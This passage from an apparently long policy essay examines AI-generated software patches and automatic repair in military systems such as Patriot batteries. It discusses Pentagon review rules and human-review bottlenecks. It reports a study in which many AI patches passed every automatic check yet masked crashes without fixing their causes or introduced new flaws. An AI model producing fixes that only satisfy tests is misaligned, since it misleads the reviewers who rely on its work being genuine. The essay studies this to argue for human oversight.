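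After the contest, researchers gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler patching programs, along with the inputs that triggered them. Two people independently reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general programming tool, and 26 of 57 from a small program designed for security patches. The AI usage cost about $340 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks.

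Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash but left its cause in place, for example by adding a fixed limit to a loop that should have ended by itself. Others repaired the code in one place but not in another, as Patriot's programmers had done. One patch gave the edges of an image the wrong colours, and another removed a line that released memory, so the program would gradually use more of it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of such work, also describes patches that treat a symptom or replace one weakness with another.

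Both patching programs used an AI model from February 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the automatic checks would still pass any mistake that the tests do not cover, and a more capable model may make mistakes that are harder for a reviewer to spot.

The contest also concentrated on flaws that produce a clear signal, such as a crash. A targeting classifier that mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher does not crash, and neither did Patriot when its clock error grew. Success at patching web tools and document readers is good evidence that automatic repair can work for similar software on military networks, but much weaker evidence that it can work for weapons.

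### The Pentagon's rules on machine-written code

The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security, Harper reports. Other AI-generated code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code that people write. The guidance encourages staff to use AI, but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input".

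Developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI. They must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that investigators can trace a faulty component. If a model is found to make a particular mistake, a programme office could use these records to find other code it generated.

Neither Harper nor MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* mentions a deadline for the review or a requirement that the reviewer be independent of the developer. A developer might therefore be able to ask an AI for a change and then approve it alone. That would satisfy the demand for a human decision but offer less protection than the two independent reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

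The rules appear to cover software in weapons. One stated aim is to "maximize lethality", although their full title, given in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), does not mention weapons. The rules apply to acquisition programmes and national security systems of any value, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. They also call for using the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster procedure for buying and updating software, which the Department of Defense's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) says is suitable for weapon systems. MeriTalk mentions exemptions for some classified and national security software, but these seem to concern sharing code between offices, not reviewing it.

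If so, a system like those in the AI Cyber Challenge could write a patch for a Patriot battery but could not install it without a person's approval. The rules apply less clearly to a munition that retrains its classifier in flight, because retraining may not change any code.

Human review could become the slowest part of a repair. In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (2025), Sean Lavelle describes using AI to build a planning tool for Navy submarine hunters. An aviator asked for it at 9:04 a.m. and had a working version of more than 5,000 lines by 12:40 p.m. A reviewer who reads 250 lines an hour would need more than 20 hours to check it. The Pentagon's guide on Code.mil says that AI turns developers from creators into reviewers, so a military may save little time unless it also has more people who can review.

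Lord and Patt argue in *Compiling Advantage* that the ability to update software quickly is becoming a foundation of military advantage, and that the Pentagon's process for authorising software is one of the bottlenecks. Their argument is a good reason to shorten approvals that add only paperwork, but it does not show that commanders benefit from getting a faulty update sooner.

The Pentagon also has few people to monitor AI after deployment. Congress's auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report in October 2026, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once deployed. The division that helps teach responsible use of AI was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring,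 there may be no equivalent of the Israeli data to show that a repair is needed.

### Which repairs can be automatic

An automatic repair is easiest to justify when engineers can test it completely beforehand and people can undo it without lasting harm. Few repairs fully meet both conditions, so the decision to automate also depends on what a faulty repair could do before anyone notices.

| Repair | Can a test show beforehand that it works? | Can people undo it? | Reasonable trigger |
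|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an air-defence battery after eight hours | Yes | The battery returns, but a missile may get through meanwhile | Automatic, if no attack is under way and another battery covers the area |
| Return a convoy planner to its last approved version | Largely, because people have already used it | Yes | Automatic, with a notice to its users |
| Cut an infected computer off from a vehicle's network | Yes, if engineers test the vehicle without that computer | Yes, by reconnecting it | Automatic, unless the vehicle needs the computer to move or defend itself |
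| Install a machine-written patch in the convoy planner | Only for behaviour that the tests cover | Yes, but trucks may already be on a dangerous road | A person |
| Replace the clock code in Patriot | Only with a test longer than any expected period of use | Yes, but not the effects of a missed missile | A person |
| Load a retrained classifier into a munition | Only for conditions that the test images cover | Not after an attack | A person, after testing and a weapons review |

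In the first three cases, engineers write and test the repair before the fault occurs, so the machine controls only the timing. In the others, the repair is new. Whether a repair is new matters more than whether a machine or a person wrote it, because a new patch from a tired programmer can be as dangerous as one from an AI.

Undoing a repair can cause harm. If a security patch breaks the convoy planner, restoring the old version also restores the flaw that an attacker may be using. A change that helps Patriot recognise more missiles might also make it more likely to fire on friendly aircraft, which it did in 2003, and a later update could not reverse the crew's deaths. Changes to software on a weapon are therefore much harder to reverse than changes to the same software in an office.

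Parnas lists four conditions under which he had seen software cope with its own failures. People could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting damage. These conditions are also a useful test for automatic repairs. A network of office computers may meet all of them, but identical Patriot batteries do not, because they share the same faults and have only seconds to intercept a missile. If six batteries restarted automatically at the same moment, a whole region would be undefended.

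Software can reduce the danger from a flaw while people review the repair. If a patching program finds a flaw in the part of a convoy planner that reads outside road reports, it could switch that part off at once and send the patch to an engineer. Users would lose some information for an hour, but the planner would not run untested code. This approach suits a weapon only if the weapon can work safely without the disabled function.

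An armed force can also limit the harm from a wrongly approved repair by installing the new software on one battery and checking that the battery still tracks aircraft and missiles before updating the others. Each wartime update required a shutdown of at least one to two hours, so updating all six batteries at Dhahran in turn would have taken at least six to twelve hours, plus the time for checks. The corrected software had been ready for nine days when the Scud struck.
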